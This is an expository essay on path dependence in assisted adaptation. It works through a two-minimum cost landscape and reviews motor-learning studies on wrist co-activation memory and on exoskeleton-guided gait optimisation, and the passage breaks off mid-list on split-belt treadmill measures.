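# Path Dependence in Assisted Human Adaptation: Whose Optimum Does a Person Reach?

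## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In assisted adaptation, a person changes how they act, what they can do or what they prefer while an *assistant*, such as a therapist, an experimenter, a device or an AI system, sets the conditions. Assistants work largely through *restrictions*, which are limits on the person's options. A restriction can remove an option, make it burdensome, or make its result depend on how the assistant responds. The person adjusts, the restrictions change, and this cycle repeats until the assistant lifts the restrictions, which is the *release*. The *endpoint* is the behaviour, skill level or preference at which adaptation settles.

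The question is whether this process ends at the option best by the person's own measure, or at one determined by the order and kind of the restrictions.

A tennis pupil with a poor backhand could hit it with two hands, with one hand and topspin, or with one hand and slice. The teacher considers two hands a crutch and forbids them for a month, so the pupil falls back on the slice. Then the teacher forbids the slice too, and after some bad weeks the pupil develops a one-handed topspin stroke. In spring the teacher lifts both bans, and the pupil keeps using one-handed topspin. Watching the pupil play doesn't show whether the bans got the pupil past two worse habits to the best backhand for this pupil's body, or whether topspin was just the stroke left over. In the second case, a teacher who began by forbidding one-handed strokes would have produced a pupil equally content with two hands.

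*Advice from “pracademics” of how to apply ecological dynamics theory* (Chow, Button and colleagues, 2023) gathers the views of people who both coach and do research. One of them, the Olympic canoe slalom coach Craig Morris, objects to constraints so tight that they may leave the athlete only the coach's preferred solution. He thinks setting such constraints differs little from telling the athlete the answer.

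### Landscapes, optima and basins

A *cost landscape* assigns a cost to each thing a person could do, using a stated measure such as effort, error or time. If options lie along the ground and cost is height, adaptation looks like a ball rolling downhill. Ecologists use the same picture for lakes and fisheries that can settle into more than one lasting state, and Beisner et al. (2003) explain it clearly.

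The person's *own optimum* is the option that is best by their own measure when the assistant imposes no restriction. It is the lowest point of the whole unrestricted landscape. A *local optimum* is an option better than all those close to it, though a better one may exist further away. Each local optimum is the bottom of a dip in the landscape, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which adaptation leads to it. Two people who start a step apart, on either side of a ridge between two basins, will end up far from each other.

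Hossner and Zahno (2022), in *Beyond task-space exploration*, describe a skier who has long practised alone in powder snow and settled on leaning well back. The technique is stable, but it may keep the skier from ever controlling the turns properly. In landscape terms, the skier is in a local optimum, where small corrections only make things worse. They suggest having the skier exaggerate leaning back and then forward, which is a form of *exploration*, meaning trying options other than the one currently preferred. The variation has to be large enough to take the skier out of the local optimum, but they do not recommend maximum variation as a general principle.

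### A landscape with two minima

Suppose a single number x describes everything the person could do, and the cost of doing x is

(x² − 1)² − 0.3x.

The squared term makes two dips, near x = 1 and x = −1, and the small term −0.3x tilts the ground so that the right-hand dip is deeper. To find the flat points, set the slope 4x³ − 4x − 0.3 to zero. There are three:

| Option x | Cost | What it is |
|---|---|---|
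| 1.04 | −0.31 | the own optimum |
| −0.075 | 1.01 | the top of the barrier |
| −0.96 | 0.29 | a local optimum, and a worse one |

(Only differences in cost matter, so the negative number is harmless.)

Assume the simplest kind of adaptation, in which the person takes small steps in whichever direction lowers the cost and stops when no small step helps. If a restriction rules out the present position, the person moves to the nearest permitted option and continues from there.

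If left alone at x = 0.5, this person moves downhill to 1.04. Suppose instead that the assistant permits only x ≤ −0.2. The person moves to −0.2, which is to the left of the barrier, and then downhill to −0.96. When the assistant lifts the restriction, the person stays near −0.96 because every small step toward 1.04 goes uphill, even though that option is better and available again.

By contrast, the restriction x ≥ 0 helps someone who is already at −0.96 when the assistant arrives. It moves this person to 0, just past the barrier, where the ground slopes down to the right. The person then reaches 1.04 and stays there after release.

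The order of the two restrictions determines where the person finishes. If x ≤ −0.2 comes first and x ≥ 0 second, the person finishes at 1.04, and in the reverse order at −0.96. This holds from any starting point, because each restriction is strong enough to erase the effect of whatever came before it. The assistant uses the same two restrictions in both cases, and the landscape is the same at the end as at the beginning.

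How far a person at −0.96 must explore to escape depends on whether they will accept worse results for a while. Every option between −0.96 and about 0.57 is worse than staying put, so a person who goes back whenever a trial is worse than the present option needs a single jump of about 1.5 to find an improvement. A person who tolerates worse results for a while needs to explore only about 0.89, which is enough to cross the barrier and improve from there by following the slope.

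The model leaves out memory. A person who had once settled at 1.04 might remember that point and return directly to it after release, despite the barrier. The trap is therefore most convincing for a learner who never reached 1.04, like the person who started at 0.5.

### Path dependence and hysteresis

*Path dependence* means that the endpoint depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. The idea comes from economic history. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it to explain why typists still use a keyboard layout that emerged from attempts to stop an early machine's typebars from jamming. Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was adapted to that layout. Offices therefore bought machines to suit trained typists, and learners chose the layout that offices owned. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In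 by Historical Events*, gave a general model in which technologies improve as more people adopt them, and chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may be inefficient.

One version of Arthur's model, reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, shows how sensible choices can add up to a poor result. Technique A gives its first adopter a return of 10 and technique B gives 4, so the first adopter chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who also chooses A, and so on. After 90 adoptions, A's return is 19. B's would have been 31 if those 90 people had chosen it, but nobody had a reason to choose it first.

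A path-dependent outcome is not necessarily bad. Puffert recounts a long dispute over this point, in which the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the rival Dvorak keyboard is at most a few per cent more efficient than QWERTY. QWERTY may therefore have prevailed because of its history without being much worse than Dvorak. Likewise, the tennis pupil's stroke may be fine even if the bans determined it.

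Economists and political scientists have used the term "path dependence" loosely, and Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, defines it more precisely. Page reserves the term for processes in which the order of events can matter, which excludes the many processes where it matters only which events occurred. The worked example qualifies, since reversing the two restrictions changes the endpoint. Page also distinguishes between the next outcome depending on the past and the long-run result depending on it. What a pupil does on Tuesday nearly always depends on Monday's lesson, but we can infer very little from that about where the pupil will settle.

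Increasing returns of the keyboard kind are not required. Page argues that almost any constraint can produce path dependence by excluding options, and this is why an idea about markets carries over to a single person under restrictions. Bednar and Page (2018), in *When Order Affects Performance*, took a step in that direction with a model in which the behaviour people learn in new institutions depends on the institutions they have already lived under. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, applied the idea to individual users of chatbots. In the logs of nearly 8,000 people, users' ways of phrasing requests settled within a handful of sessions, and wording from the earliest ones kept coming back. (The logs show a correlation. They cannot show that the early sessions caused the later habits.)

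Page also cites a theorem that gives a mathematical reason to care about exploration. It applies to processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If some route, however unlikely, leads from every state to every other, then the long-run pattern of outcomes is the same from every starting point. A person who only ever steps downhill breaks this condition, because no route leads out of a dip. A person who now and then tries an option at random, and keeps it if it lies lower, will eventually get from −0.96 to near 1.04, though Page concedes that the wait may be long enough to make the prediction meaningless.

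A related idea is *hysteresis*, in which a change remains after the condition that caused it has gone. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnetic field is switched off. The same landscape can show hysteresis even without a ban. Suppose the person starts at 1.04 and the assistant adds a charge that rises by k for each unit of x to the right. With k = 1, the person drifts left to about 0.90 and returns to 1.04 when the charge ends, so there is no hysteresis. With k = 2, the right-hand dip no longer exists (it disappears at about k = 1.84) and the person slides all the way to −1.17. Removing the charge restores the landscape exactly, but the person then settles at −0.96 instead of returning to 1.04. To undo the change, the assistant would have to push the other way, with a charge that rises by at least 1.24 for each unit to the left.

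Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, found a gap of this sort in a mathematical model of a population whose members choose between working alone and working with AI. With one set of parameters, adoption jumped when the benefit of AI rose to about 0.93, and did not fall back until the benefit dropped to about 0.33. Between those two values, you need to know the population's history as well as the present benefit to tell which state it is in.

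### Four ways an assistant can fix the endpoint

An assistant can move the person into another basin. Both the restriction x ≤ −0.2 and the charge of 2 per unit do this. After release, the person's landscape and measure are the same as before, but the person reaches a different endpoint and stays there.

Even without pushing a person anywhere, an assistant can also prevent the exploration needed to find a better option. Suppose a person's current habit is at −0.96, and a careful helper corrects every departure of more than half a unit. Every trial the helper allows turns out worse than the habit, so the person reasonably concludes from the evidence that the habit is best. Morris's complaint about overly tight constraints also applies here, since they lead athletes to match what the coach knows and never explore the activity itself.

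An assistant can also change the landscape only while it is present. With the charge of 1 per unit, the person settled at 0.90, a local optimum under those conditions but slightly below their own optimum of 1.04. This influence can seem mild because it ends at release, but some assistants are never removed, and a person who always acts with a device or a piece of software may never encounter the unassisted landscape. If such an assistant is removed, a drop in performance is easy to misread. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that the drop may mean only that a useful tool is missing and that the person's own ability is unchanged.

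Finally, an assistant can change the person's measure itself. Long contact with the assistant might lead the person at −0.96 to value things differently, so that −0.3x in the cost becomes +0.3x. The left-hand dip would then be the deeper one, with its lowest point at −1.04. The person would move less than a tenth of a unit and reach their own optimum by the new measure. If asked, they would accurately report being satisfied. Users of language models may already be familiar with something milder. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work on "criteria drift", in which people's standards of quality shift in response to the outputs they see.

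The natural way to tell some of these apart is to end the assistance. Beisner et al. recommend the same test in ecology, where researchers stop the manipulation and watch whether the system goes back. If the person returns to the earlier behaviour, the assistant probably altered the landscape only temporarily. If the person keeps the new behaviour, the test is less informative, because a new basin, a lack of exploration and a new measure can all have that effect. Comparing the person's states before and after assistance is also unreliable, since people change through practice and the passing of time as well. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore compare a person's state after assistance with the state the person would have reached under a different course of events.

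An assistant can use any of these four mechanisms well or badly. *Steering*, a narrower term, means shaping a person's adaptation toward an endpoint that the assistant selects and that the person would not choose by their own measure or judgment. The restriction x ≥ 0 forced someone out of a settled habit, but it was not steering if the cost formula really was that person's measure.

### Best by which measure?

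That proviso matters because "own optimum" presupposes a measure, and people can dispute which measure is right even for a dart throw. Hossner and Zahno consider a dart that leaves the hand two metres from the board, at the height of the bull's eye. Ignoring air resistance, a launch angle of 45 degrees needs the least speed, about 4.4 metres per second, so it is the optimum if the measure is speed. But at flatter angles a wider range of speeds still hits the target, so a player who cares about tolerance for error should throw flatter and harder. How flat depends on the player, since not everyone can throw fast enough for a very flat angle.

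Teachers face the same problem. When practitioners ask whether to teach technique first, Jia Yi Chow, who trains physical education teachers, asks whether they want the best form or a pupil who achieves the task in their own functional way. A pupil can be at the optimum by one of these standards and well short of it by the other. The option that takes the least effort today may leave the person less skilled next year, so somebody has to decide how much next year counts. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues don't combine competence, reliance, bias and the other measures into a single score, because these can move in different directions after the same assistance. In some cases there may be no measure to consult beforehand, if people construct their preferences as they choose.

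## The wrist experiment: people repeat the solution they were made to use

The landscape with two minima left out memory. A person who had once found the better option might remember it and go straight back to it after release. Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues (2010) put people in nearly that position in *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization*. A device shook each participant's wrist, and participants could keep the shaking small in two ways, one much more strenuous than the other. After using both, people kept using whichever they had used last, even when it was the strenuous one.

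Most earlier movement experiments could not have revealed this, because tasks such as reaching for a target have a single best solution. Everyday tasks often have more than one. If someone jolts your arm while you hold a glass of water, you can stiffen the arm so that it hardly moves, or relax it so that it moves further but gently.

### How the device gave the task two solutions

Participants stood with one forearm fixed to a motorised device that rocked the wrist back and forth. A red bar on a screen showed the size of the movement, which participants had to keep within 3 degrees. Each trial lasted 110 seconds, during which the rocking slowed in steps from 6.5 to 4 shakes per second. These shakes were too fast to counter one by one, so participants could only adjust their *co-activation*, meaning how hard they tensed opposing muscles at the same time.

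Electrodes over two wrist muscles, one that bends the joint and one that extends it, measured co-activation as a percentage of the person's maximum. The participants did not know that this signal also controlled the motor. A formula set the size of the shaking from the current co-activation and frequency, so that the shaking was small when co-activation was low or high and too large in between. The motor imposed this movement however stiff the wrist was, so tensing affected the shaking only by changing the electrode signal.

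The experimenters therefore determined how the two acceptable bands compared. They made the bands about equally wide and allowed about the same minimum shaking in each, so the main difference was effort.

In a free trial, participants saw only the red bar. In a forced trial, a second bar showed their co-activation for the first five seconds, and they had to hold it at 30% of maximum (in the low band) or 70% (in the high band). The second bar then disappeared and the rest of the trial was free. After one training trial, each person did five sets of three:

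| Set | Type | Where the trials began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | wherever the person chose |
| 2 | forced | in the other band |
| 3 | free | wherever the person chose |
| 4 | forced | back in the original band |
| 5 | free | wherever the person chose |

Five people did this with the bands far apart, and ten did it with the bands moving closer together during each trial. Another five did a shorter experiment with no forced trials.

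### What the participants did

When the bands were far apart, all five people stayed in the band they had just been forced to use once they were free again. Their co-activation differed from the preceding forced set by only about 7% of maximum, while the two bands were about 40% apart. Some people therefore went back to straining even though they had already done the task with much less effort.

Only fifteen seconds of enforced co-activation, spread over three forced trials, was enough to determine how people did the next three free trials.

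The ten people in the other version began each forced trial in the required band, but as the bands drew together they jumped back to the level they had used in their earlier free trials. When they were free again, they repeated the whole pattern, including the jump, at about the same shaking frequency. Each jump took them through a stretch of strong shaking, and they could see the bar leave the target. Nobody had asked them to combine the forced start with their older habit, and it wasn't the optimal way to do the task.

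Most participants seem not to have known they were repeating anything. Eight of the ten said they had no strategy beyond keeping the bar inside the target. The other two said they had tried to hold their co-activation constant, but in the recordings it varied much as everyone else's did.

### Memory as a cause of path dependence

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that people's actions are determined jointly by error, effort and motor memory, which is their term for an unconscious tendency to repeat recent muscle activity. They give a general cost formula for error and effort but none for memory. Adding a simple term for memory shows why the order of events matters.

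Suppose the easy solution takes 30 units of effort and the strenuous one takes 70, both give equal error, and memory adds a penalty M to whichever solution the person did not use last. After easy trials, the total is 30 for the easy solution and 70 + M for the strenuous one, so the person stays with the easy solution. After strenuous trials, the total is 30 + M for the easy solution and 70 for the strenuous one, so the person keeps using the strenuous solution if M is above 40. If M is below 40, everyone ends up at the easy solution, whichever one they used before.

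The results fit the case where M is large. The third and fifth sets had the same device, instructions and frequencies, yet each person used different bands in the two sets. A fixed preference for one band cannot explain this, and neither can fatigue, since some people moved up between those sets and others moved down.

The five people in the shorter experiment did three trials in which the shaking sped up and one in which it slowed down, and they used similar co-activation at each frequency in both directions. When the frequency suddenly jumped back to an earlier value, they returned to the level they had used for it before, even if their current level would have worked. These results helped to show that they had learned which level of muscle activity to use at each frequency, not just a sequence of contractions or an instruction to start at 70%.

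People did save effort within a band. In the version with converging bands, they relaxed by about 0.25% of maximum per second, roughly twice as fast as they could have while keeping the shaking constant. This is the downhill adaptation in the two-dip model. Memory explains which dip each trial began in.

If memory causes the problem, forgetting might solve it. *Learning with Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems* (Hirashima and Nozaki, 2012) simulated a network of 1,000 model neurons learning to produce forces. When the network learned from errors alone, it became accurate after about 500 trials and then stopped changing, and its final level of effort depended on where it had started. When each connection also weakened very slightly on every trial, the network reached the same least-effort solution from every starting point tested.

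Suppose two muscles must together produce a force of 1 and currently contribute 0.9 and 0.1. An even split would minimise the sum of squares, the usual measure of effort, but error correction alone leaves the split unchanged because the total is already correct. Forgetting shrinks both contributions in proportion. Error correction then makes up the shortfall by adding equally to both, which leaves the split a little more even. At the simulation's forgetting rate of one part in 10,000 per trial, the difference between the muscles would halve about every 6,900 trials.

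This gradual drift is possible because every split along the way is equally accurate. It could help someone relax within a band, but it would not get them past the strong shaking between bands. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that leaving a local optimum may take conscious effort or outside influence. In their example, high jumpers had refined the straddle technique for years before Dick Fosbury introduced a more efficient one.

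### Is repeating a solution a mistake?

Calling the high band worse assumes that the participants themselves cared about effort. The instructions mentioned only the bar, and both bands were fine by that standard. But the participants relaxed within each band even though nothing required them to, so they evidently cared about effort to some degree.

A stronger defence of repetition is that planning a movement also takes effort. On this view, the person's own optimum includes the effort of working out what to do, so a strenuous solution that is ready to use may take less effort overall than an easy one that needs a new plan. Schütz (2025), in *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?*, applied this idea to people opening a column of drawers from top to bottom or bottom to top. Their hand posture at each drawer was partly carried over from the one before. The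 share carried over was 13.1% for neighbouring drawers and 7.7% when the drawers were twice as far apart. Schütz also describes earlier work in which making one drawer harder to pull reduced the carry-over, as we would expect if people weigh planning against physical effort.

Reusing a solution saves the effort of planning a new one, but that saving would have to be very large to explain the wrist result. *Shifts of the point-of-change can be attributed to a lower mechanical cost* reports that people choosing between two grips reuse the previous one only within a "range of indifference", where both are about equally comfortable. The two wrist solutions differed by 40% of maximum co-activation, which is too much to count as indifference. A trial also lasted nearly two minutes, which gave the easier solution plenty of time to make up for the effort of planning it. Nobody measured that effort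 in the wrist task, so planning can't be ruled out, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

In a rival account, repetition saves nothing. Warburton, Brookes and colleagues (2024), in *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature*, had 152 people steer a cursor around an obstacle that shifted a little between trials. Participants kept passing it on the same side even after the other way had become shorter. The researchers reproduced this with a model that only updates its estimate of how likely each action is to succeed. A success raises the estimate for that action, so the model chooses it again. The tendency was weaker in two smaller experiments, one that gave people an extra 1.5 seconds before moving and one that made the task mentally easier.

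Time to prepare also mattered in *Dissociable use-dependent processes for volitional goal-directed reaching* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022). People who mostly reached towards one target veered towards it when another appeared, by an average of 28 degrees for the most distant target. With a half-second delay before moving, the bias shrank to about 3 degrees, and rewarding accurate reaches to the usual target did not change it.

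So haste explains much of the repetition in quick movements. It is a less convincing explanation for the wrist task, where people had nearly two minutes per trial. Still, changing bands during a trial meant passing through strong shaking, so it was easiest to choose a band at the start. An extra pause then might have reduced the repetition, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test this.

### How well the result holds up

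The main evidence comes from single sessions with fifteen people, thirteen of them men. The three free trials take five and a half minutes, which is long enough to show that the next outcome depends on the past but too short to show much about where people would finally settle. Ganesh and colleagues report that people also kept to a worse solution during about an hour of continuous exposure, but they did not test anyone on a later day. For walking, *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning* reports a small after-effect of repetition that never fully washed out.

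*The CNS Stochastically Selects Motor Plan Utilizing Extrinsic and Intrinsic Representations* (Kodl, Ganesh and Burdet, 2011) is the closest follow-up and shares two authors with the original study. Seven people moved a stylus smoothly through four numbered points, and most used one of two routes. One route was somewhat less efficient, chiefly because it required higher speeds. Added together, the counts given for each person show that this route made up about 5% of free movements at first. Its share rose to 49% after a session of tracing it, then fell to 27% after a session of tracing the other. As in the wrist task, recent practice shifted what people did, and some of the first shift survived practice on the other route. But most people mixed the two routes, so the all-or-nothing switch in the wrist task may be partly due to the barrier that the experimenters built into it.

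An independent group, De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), found in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* that people kept their old habits even without forced trials. Six participants moved a cursor with signals from their wrist muscles, and the researchers then secretly stopped one muscle from affecting it. Participants still hit the targets by scaling up their old pattern of muscle use. This meant tensing the useless muscle nearly three times as hard as before, and they had not reduced this after 768 trials. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might have changed this, but ask why people quickly learned to do the altered task and did not learn to do it efficiently. Unlike participants in the 2010 experiment, who had already used the easier pattern, these participants would have had to discover a new one.

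People don't always repeat their earlier solution, though. In *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, Schütz (2026) found the opposite order effect when people walked through gaps of gradually changing width.

### Do people find the optimum without an assistant?

It would be unfair to blame an assistant for keeping people from an optimum they wouldn't have reached alone. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2016) provides a useful baseline because nobody restricted how its participants adapted. They had to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal, but not later. The points they could earn rose steadily to 100 at 2.3 seconds and then dropped to zero, and an unpleasant alarm sounded if they were late.

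Since no one's timing is perfect, the best plan is to aim early, and people whose presses vary more should aim earlier. For someone whose presses have a standard deviation of 202 milliseconds, the best aim under the scoring rule is about 356 milliseconds early. For a standard deviation of 83 milliseconds, it is about 182 milliseconds early, and aiming only 100 milliseconds early would score six or seven points fewer per press.

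Fifteen people practised for nine days, making 2,250 presses each. They saw their timing and score after every press, and the researchers had explained the scoring rule. Their timing became steadier until about the fourth day, but their aim relative to the optimum hardly improved after the second. On the last day ten of the fifteen were still aiming suboptimally. People generally made the same kind of error at the end as at the start, taking either too much risk or too little.

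The optimum here is the aim that earns the most points on average, but each person may have wanted something else. Someone who hates the alarm has reason to aim earlier, and someone who enjoys a near-perfect score has reason to aim later. Ota and colleagues could fit the behaviour by assuming that people valued points unevenly, but could not distinguish this from people misjudging how variable their own timing was. The ten may therefore have been at their own optimum all along, or they may have made a misjudgment that nine days of feedback did not correct.

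Unassisted practice therefore does not reliably lead people to the optimum, even in a simple task with a clear score. The wrist experiment also suggests this. About half of the participants chose the high band in their first free trials, before anyone had told them where to start. Their first forced start led them to an easier solution, which they kept using when free to choose, until the experimenters made them start in the high band again.

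## Walking against a resisting exoskeleton: when guidance helps people find their own optimum

At a steady speed, people tend to walk with close to the *step frequency* (the number of steps per minute) that uses the least energy. McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025) explain in *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* that quicker, shorter steps use more energy because the legs have to swing more often, while slower, longer steps use more because each landing loses energy that the next push-off has to replace.

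Jessica Selinger, Max Donelan and their colleagues studied what people do when their usual step frequency no longer uses the least energy. Forcing people's step frequency in one direction at the start led them to the gait that used the least energy, and forcing it in the other direction did no lasting harm. In the wrist experiment, by contrast, a forced start could leave people with the worse of two solutions.

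### How the device moves the cheapest gait

Participants walked on a treadmill wearing a light exoskeleton on each knee, with a motor that acted as a brake. A computer timed each step and set the resistance for the next one, with more resistance for faster stepping. Because the treadmill's speed was fixed, people could reduce the resistance only by taking slower, longer steps, which also take more energy as they lengthen. The step frequency that used the least energy was now a compromise between reducing the resistance and keeping steps from getting too long.

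Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, describe this with a simple formula. Let A be the percentage by which someone's step frequency differs from their usual one, and let the usual gait cost 1 without resistance. The cost of walking without resistance is

1 + 10(A/100)²,

and the resistance adds 1/4 + A/60. With the device on, the usual gait costs 1.25. The slope of the total, A/500 + 1/60, is zero at A = −8.3, where the cost is about 1.18. Stepping a little more slowly therefore saves nearly 6%. (In real walkers the shift was closer to 6% and the saving about 8%.)

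Strictly speaking, a person's own optimum is still the old gait, because the resistance is a restriction the experimenters imposed. But someone who has to live with a brace or a prosthesis needs the gait that is best while wearing it. If we likewise treat the resistance as part of the walker's situation, the assistance is the metronome and the instructions, and we can ask whether these lead people to the best gait for that situation.

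### Twelve minutes without improvement

Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, tested nine people on two days, using an exoskeleton that resisted fast stepping on one day and slow stepping on the other. After switching it on, the researchers let people walk as they liked for twelve minutes. On average, people didn't change their step frequency.

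The researchers then had participants explore for fifteen minutes, partly by trying fast and slow steps themselves and partly by following a metronome. When participants were free to choose again, they immediately moved towards the gait that used less energy. When the device resisted fast stepping, they ended up 5.7% below their usual step frequency, which reduced their energy use by 8.1%. When it resisted slow stepping, they ended up 6.9% above their usual frequency, which reduced their energy use by 4.0%.

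After the metronome held people at a frequency with very little resistance and then stopped, they went back within seconds to one where they met more resistance but used less energy in total, so they were not simply avoiding the resistance.

### What kind of guidance starts the search

The exploration period combined several kinds of experience, so it couldn't show which mattered. The 2019 study separated them. Its 36 participants first walked for twelve minutes with the device on and no guidance. Six gradually settled at a step frequency about 8% below their usual one, making roughly two thirds of the change in about the first minute. The other thirty stayed, on average, within 1% of their usual frequency.

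The six who adapted unaided had more variable gaits before the device was switched on. The standard deviation of their step frequency was 1.5% of its average, compared with 1.1% for the others. People with more variable gaits try a wider range of step frequencies by accident, which may be how these six noticed that some took less energy. But variability accounted for only 22% of the differences in adaptation across all 36 people, so it is a weak predictor.

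The researchers then gave the people who had not adapted one of three kinds of guidance. Each consisted of four three-minute periods, and after each period people could walk as they liked. The first of these free periods gave the clearest results:

| Kind of guidance | Gait just before the first free period | What people then did |
|---|---|---|
| Metronome at a steady tempo | slow | moved towards the new optimum |
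| Metronome at a steady tempo | fast | returned to the old gait |
| Exploring on their own | slow | moved towards the new optimum |
| Exploring on their own | fast | returned to the old gait |
| Metronome sweeping from slow to fast | the old gait | kept the old gait |

People walked to a metronome that swept through the whole range of step frequencies, including the one that required the least energy, but always returned to the starting frequency. This had no measurable effect on the frequency they chose next.

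Selinger and colleagues looked more closely at direction by comparing people whose first tempo was the slowest (15% below usual) with people whose first tempo was the fastest (10% above). The four who started slow gradually raised their tempo to 6.6% below usual, with most of the change taking about 20 steps. The five who started fast returned to their old gait after a few steps.

The slow starters seem to have adjusted their steps little by little for as long as doing so reduced the energy they used. They weren't copying the metronome's tempo or choosing the best of the gaits they had been shown, because the metronome had held them well beyond the new optimum and never guided them to it.

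By the last free period, people in the steady-tempo group had experienced all four tempos. Whether the last tempo was the slowest or the fastest, they returned to a gait near the optimum within seconds, on average 4.8% below usual. The order of the tempos no longer made a detectable difference. However, one group had only four people and the other five, and the study was designed to detect differences of 5 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points.

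### Failing to search is different from being trapped

The thirty people who kept their old gait were not in a local optimum. By the formula above, energy use with the device on is 1.25 at the old gait and 1.23 when stepping just 1% more slowly. The formula has only one minimum, so a person who kept making small changes that reduced energy use would have reached the new optimum without help.

The walkers could have saved energy by slightly changing their usual step frequency, unlike the learner stuck at x = −0.96 in the two-dip example, for whom every small change made things worse. But a 1% change in step frequency alters energy use by only 1 or 2%, which is easy to miss when steps vary in many other ways.

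These two problems call for different help. A trapped person has to get over a barrier, and if there are several dips beyond it, the assistant's push may determine which one the person ends up in. A person who hasn't searched needs only a clear experience of something better and can then find the optimum alone. Poor guidance also does less harm to someone who hasn't searched. The people who started with the fast tempo were no worse off than before, and later slow tempos brought them to the optimum.

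In Page's terms, the order of the tempos affected the next outcome but apparently not the long-run outcome. That lack of a long-run effect depended on every sequence including some slow tempos. An assistant who used only fast tempos might have left people in their old gait indefinitely, though nobody tested this.

### A learning rule for both kinds of walker

Selinger and colleagues also built a model of the search using *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for learning from the results of one's own actions. A simulated walker stores a predicted cost Q(a) for each step frequency a, and always aims for the frequency with the lowest prediction. After a step with measured cost r, it updates the prediction for the frequency it used:

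Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

The learning rate α, which the researchers set to 0.5, determines how far the prediction moves towards the new measurement. Suppose the device has just been switched on. The predicted energy use at the walker's usual frequency was 1, but the step uses 1.25, so the prediction rises to 1.125. The predictions for frequencies 1% higher and lower are still 1.001, so the walker tries one of those next. Each step that uses more energy than predicted raises the prediction only for the frequency just used, so the walker always starts searching, as the six people who adapted unaided did.

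For the other thirty, the researchers added a *reference cost*, which is the predicted cost of the gait that currently seems best. When a step at that gait costs more than expected, the walker raises every prediction by the same amount:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α(r − Q(a)) for all frequencies A.

After the same first step, the predicted cost is 1.125 at the usual frequency and 1.126 at its neighbours, so the walker stays at the usual frequency. Someone who puts on a heavy backpack might similarly conclude that walking has become harder, without considering whether a different gait would suit the load better.

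This walker starts searching only when it finds a gait that uses less energy than the reference level, which soon rises to 1.25. Walking at the fastest metronome tempo uses 1.52, too much to start a search, but walking at the slowest uses 1.225, which is just low enough. Random variation in the walker's steps then leads it to slightly faster step frequencies that use less energy, until it reaches the optimum.

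It can be sensible not to search for a new gait. Hills, wind and heavy bags all make walking take more energy, and often no other gait would help. Searching also takes energy. In *Walking with increased step length variability increases the metabolic cost of walking*, Grimmitt, Whelan and colleagues (2025) had eighteen young adults step on projected targets. Participants used about 3% more energy when they varied their step length by 10% than when they took even steps.

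The model shows that a simple rule can produce the observed behaviour, but it doesn't show that people use that rule. The researchers chose the model's details to fit their results and assumed that the slow tempos gave walkers enough experience of a lower cost to start a search. They acknowledge that an even simpler rule, which stores only the best gait so far and its cost, would reproduce the main findings.

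### More variation and steeper slopes did not start the search

If people whose gait varies more find the optimum unaided, then walking outdoors, where gait varies more than on a treadmill, ought to help people find it. In *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019) had ten people walk in the exoskeletons around an athletics track and along hilly, winding paths. On the paths, their step frequency varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill.

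The lowest-energy gait would have reduced people's energy use by 8%, and on average they took 451 of their roughly 2,500 steps within 2% of it. But after 20 minutes and two kilometres, they showed no consistent shift towards it. Their average step frequency was 121.7 steps per minute at the start and 121.9 at the end.

A few low-energy steps are evidently not enough for people to find their optimum, which fits the failure of the sweeping metronome. Wong and colleagues suspect a problem of *credit assignment*, the difficulty of working out which of many changes caused a result. If a step on a hilly path takes less energy, the reason could be step frequency, step width, walking speed or the slope of the ground. Walking to a metronome on a flat treadmill keeps nearly everything else constant, and the person can feel the lower energy use for minutes at a time. The hills may also have changed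 which gait used the least energy, since a brake at the knee can be useful when walking downhill.

Larger energy savings didn't prompt people to search for their optimum either. In *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) used cables to pull eleven people backwards or forwards at the waist, depending on their step frequency. In the steepest of three landscapes, a person's ordinary variation in step frequency changed their energy use by about 10%, compared with 3.6% in the shallowest. Nobody was guided at this stage, and the steeper slopes produced no further change in average step frequency.

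A metronome then held people at a much slower step frequency for five minutes in the intermediate landscape, which started only a small change. The energy minimum was about 6.1 units below their original frequency, where one unit is the standard deviation of a person's normal steps. People settled only 1.4 units below their original frequency, and they had already been about 0.7 units below it before the metronome started. They saved just under 5% of their energy, when they could have saved nearly 11%.

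So guidance doesn't always take people to the energy minimum, even when it starts them in the right direction. Five minutes of free walking may have been too short, or the participants may have reached their own optimum because they cared about more than energy.

### Which cost do people minimise?

Experiments on a *split-belt treadmill*, which has a separate belt for each leg, show that which gait counts as optimal depends on what is measured. When one belt runs faster, people limp at first and then gradually even out their steps. *Evidence of Energetic Optimization during Adaptation Differs for Metabolic, Mechanical, and Perceptual* (Sánchez, Park and Finley, 2017) tested whether even steps take the least energy by having thirty people match seven step patterns shown on a screen.

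The measures disagreed:

- Metabolic energy, which the researchers estimated from people's breathing, was typically lowest when the leg on the fast belt took steps about 10% longer than the other leg's.
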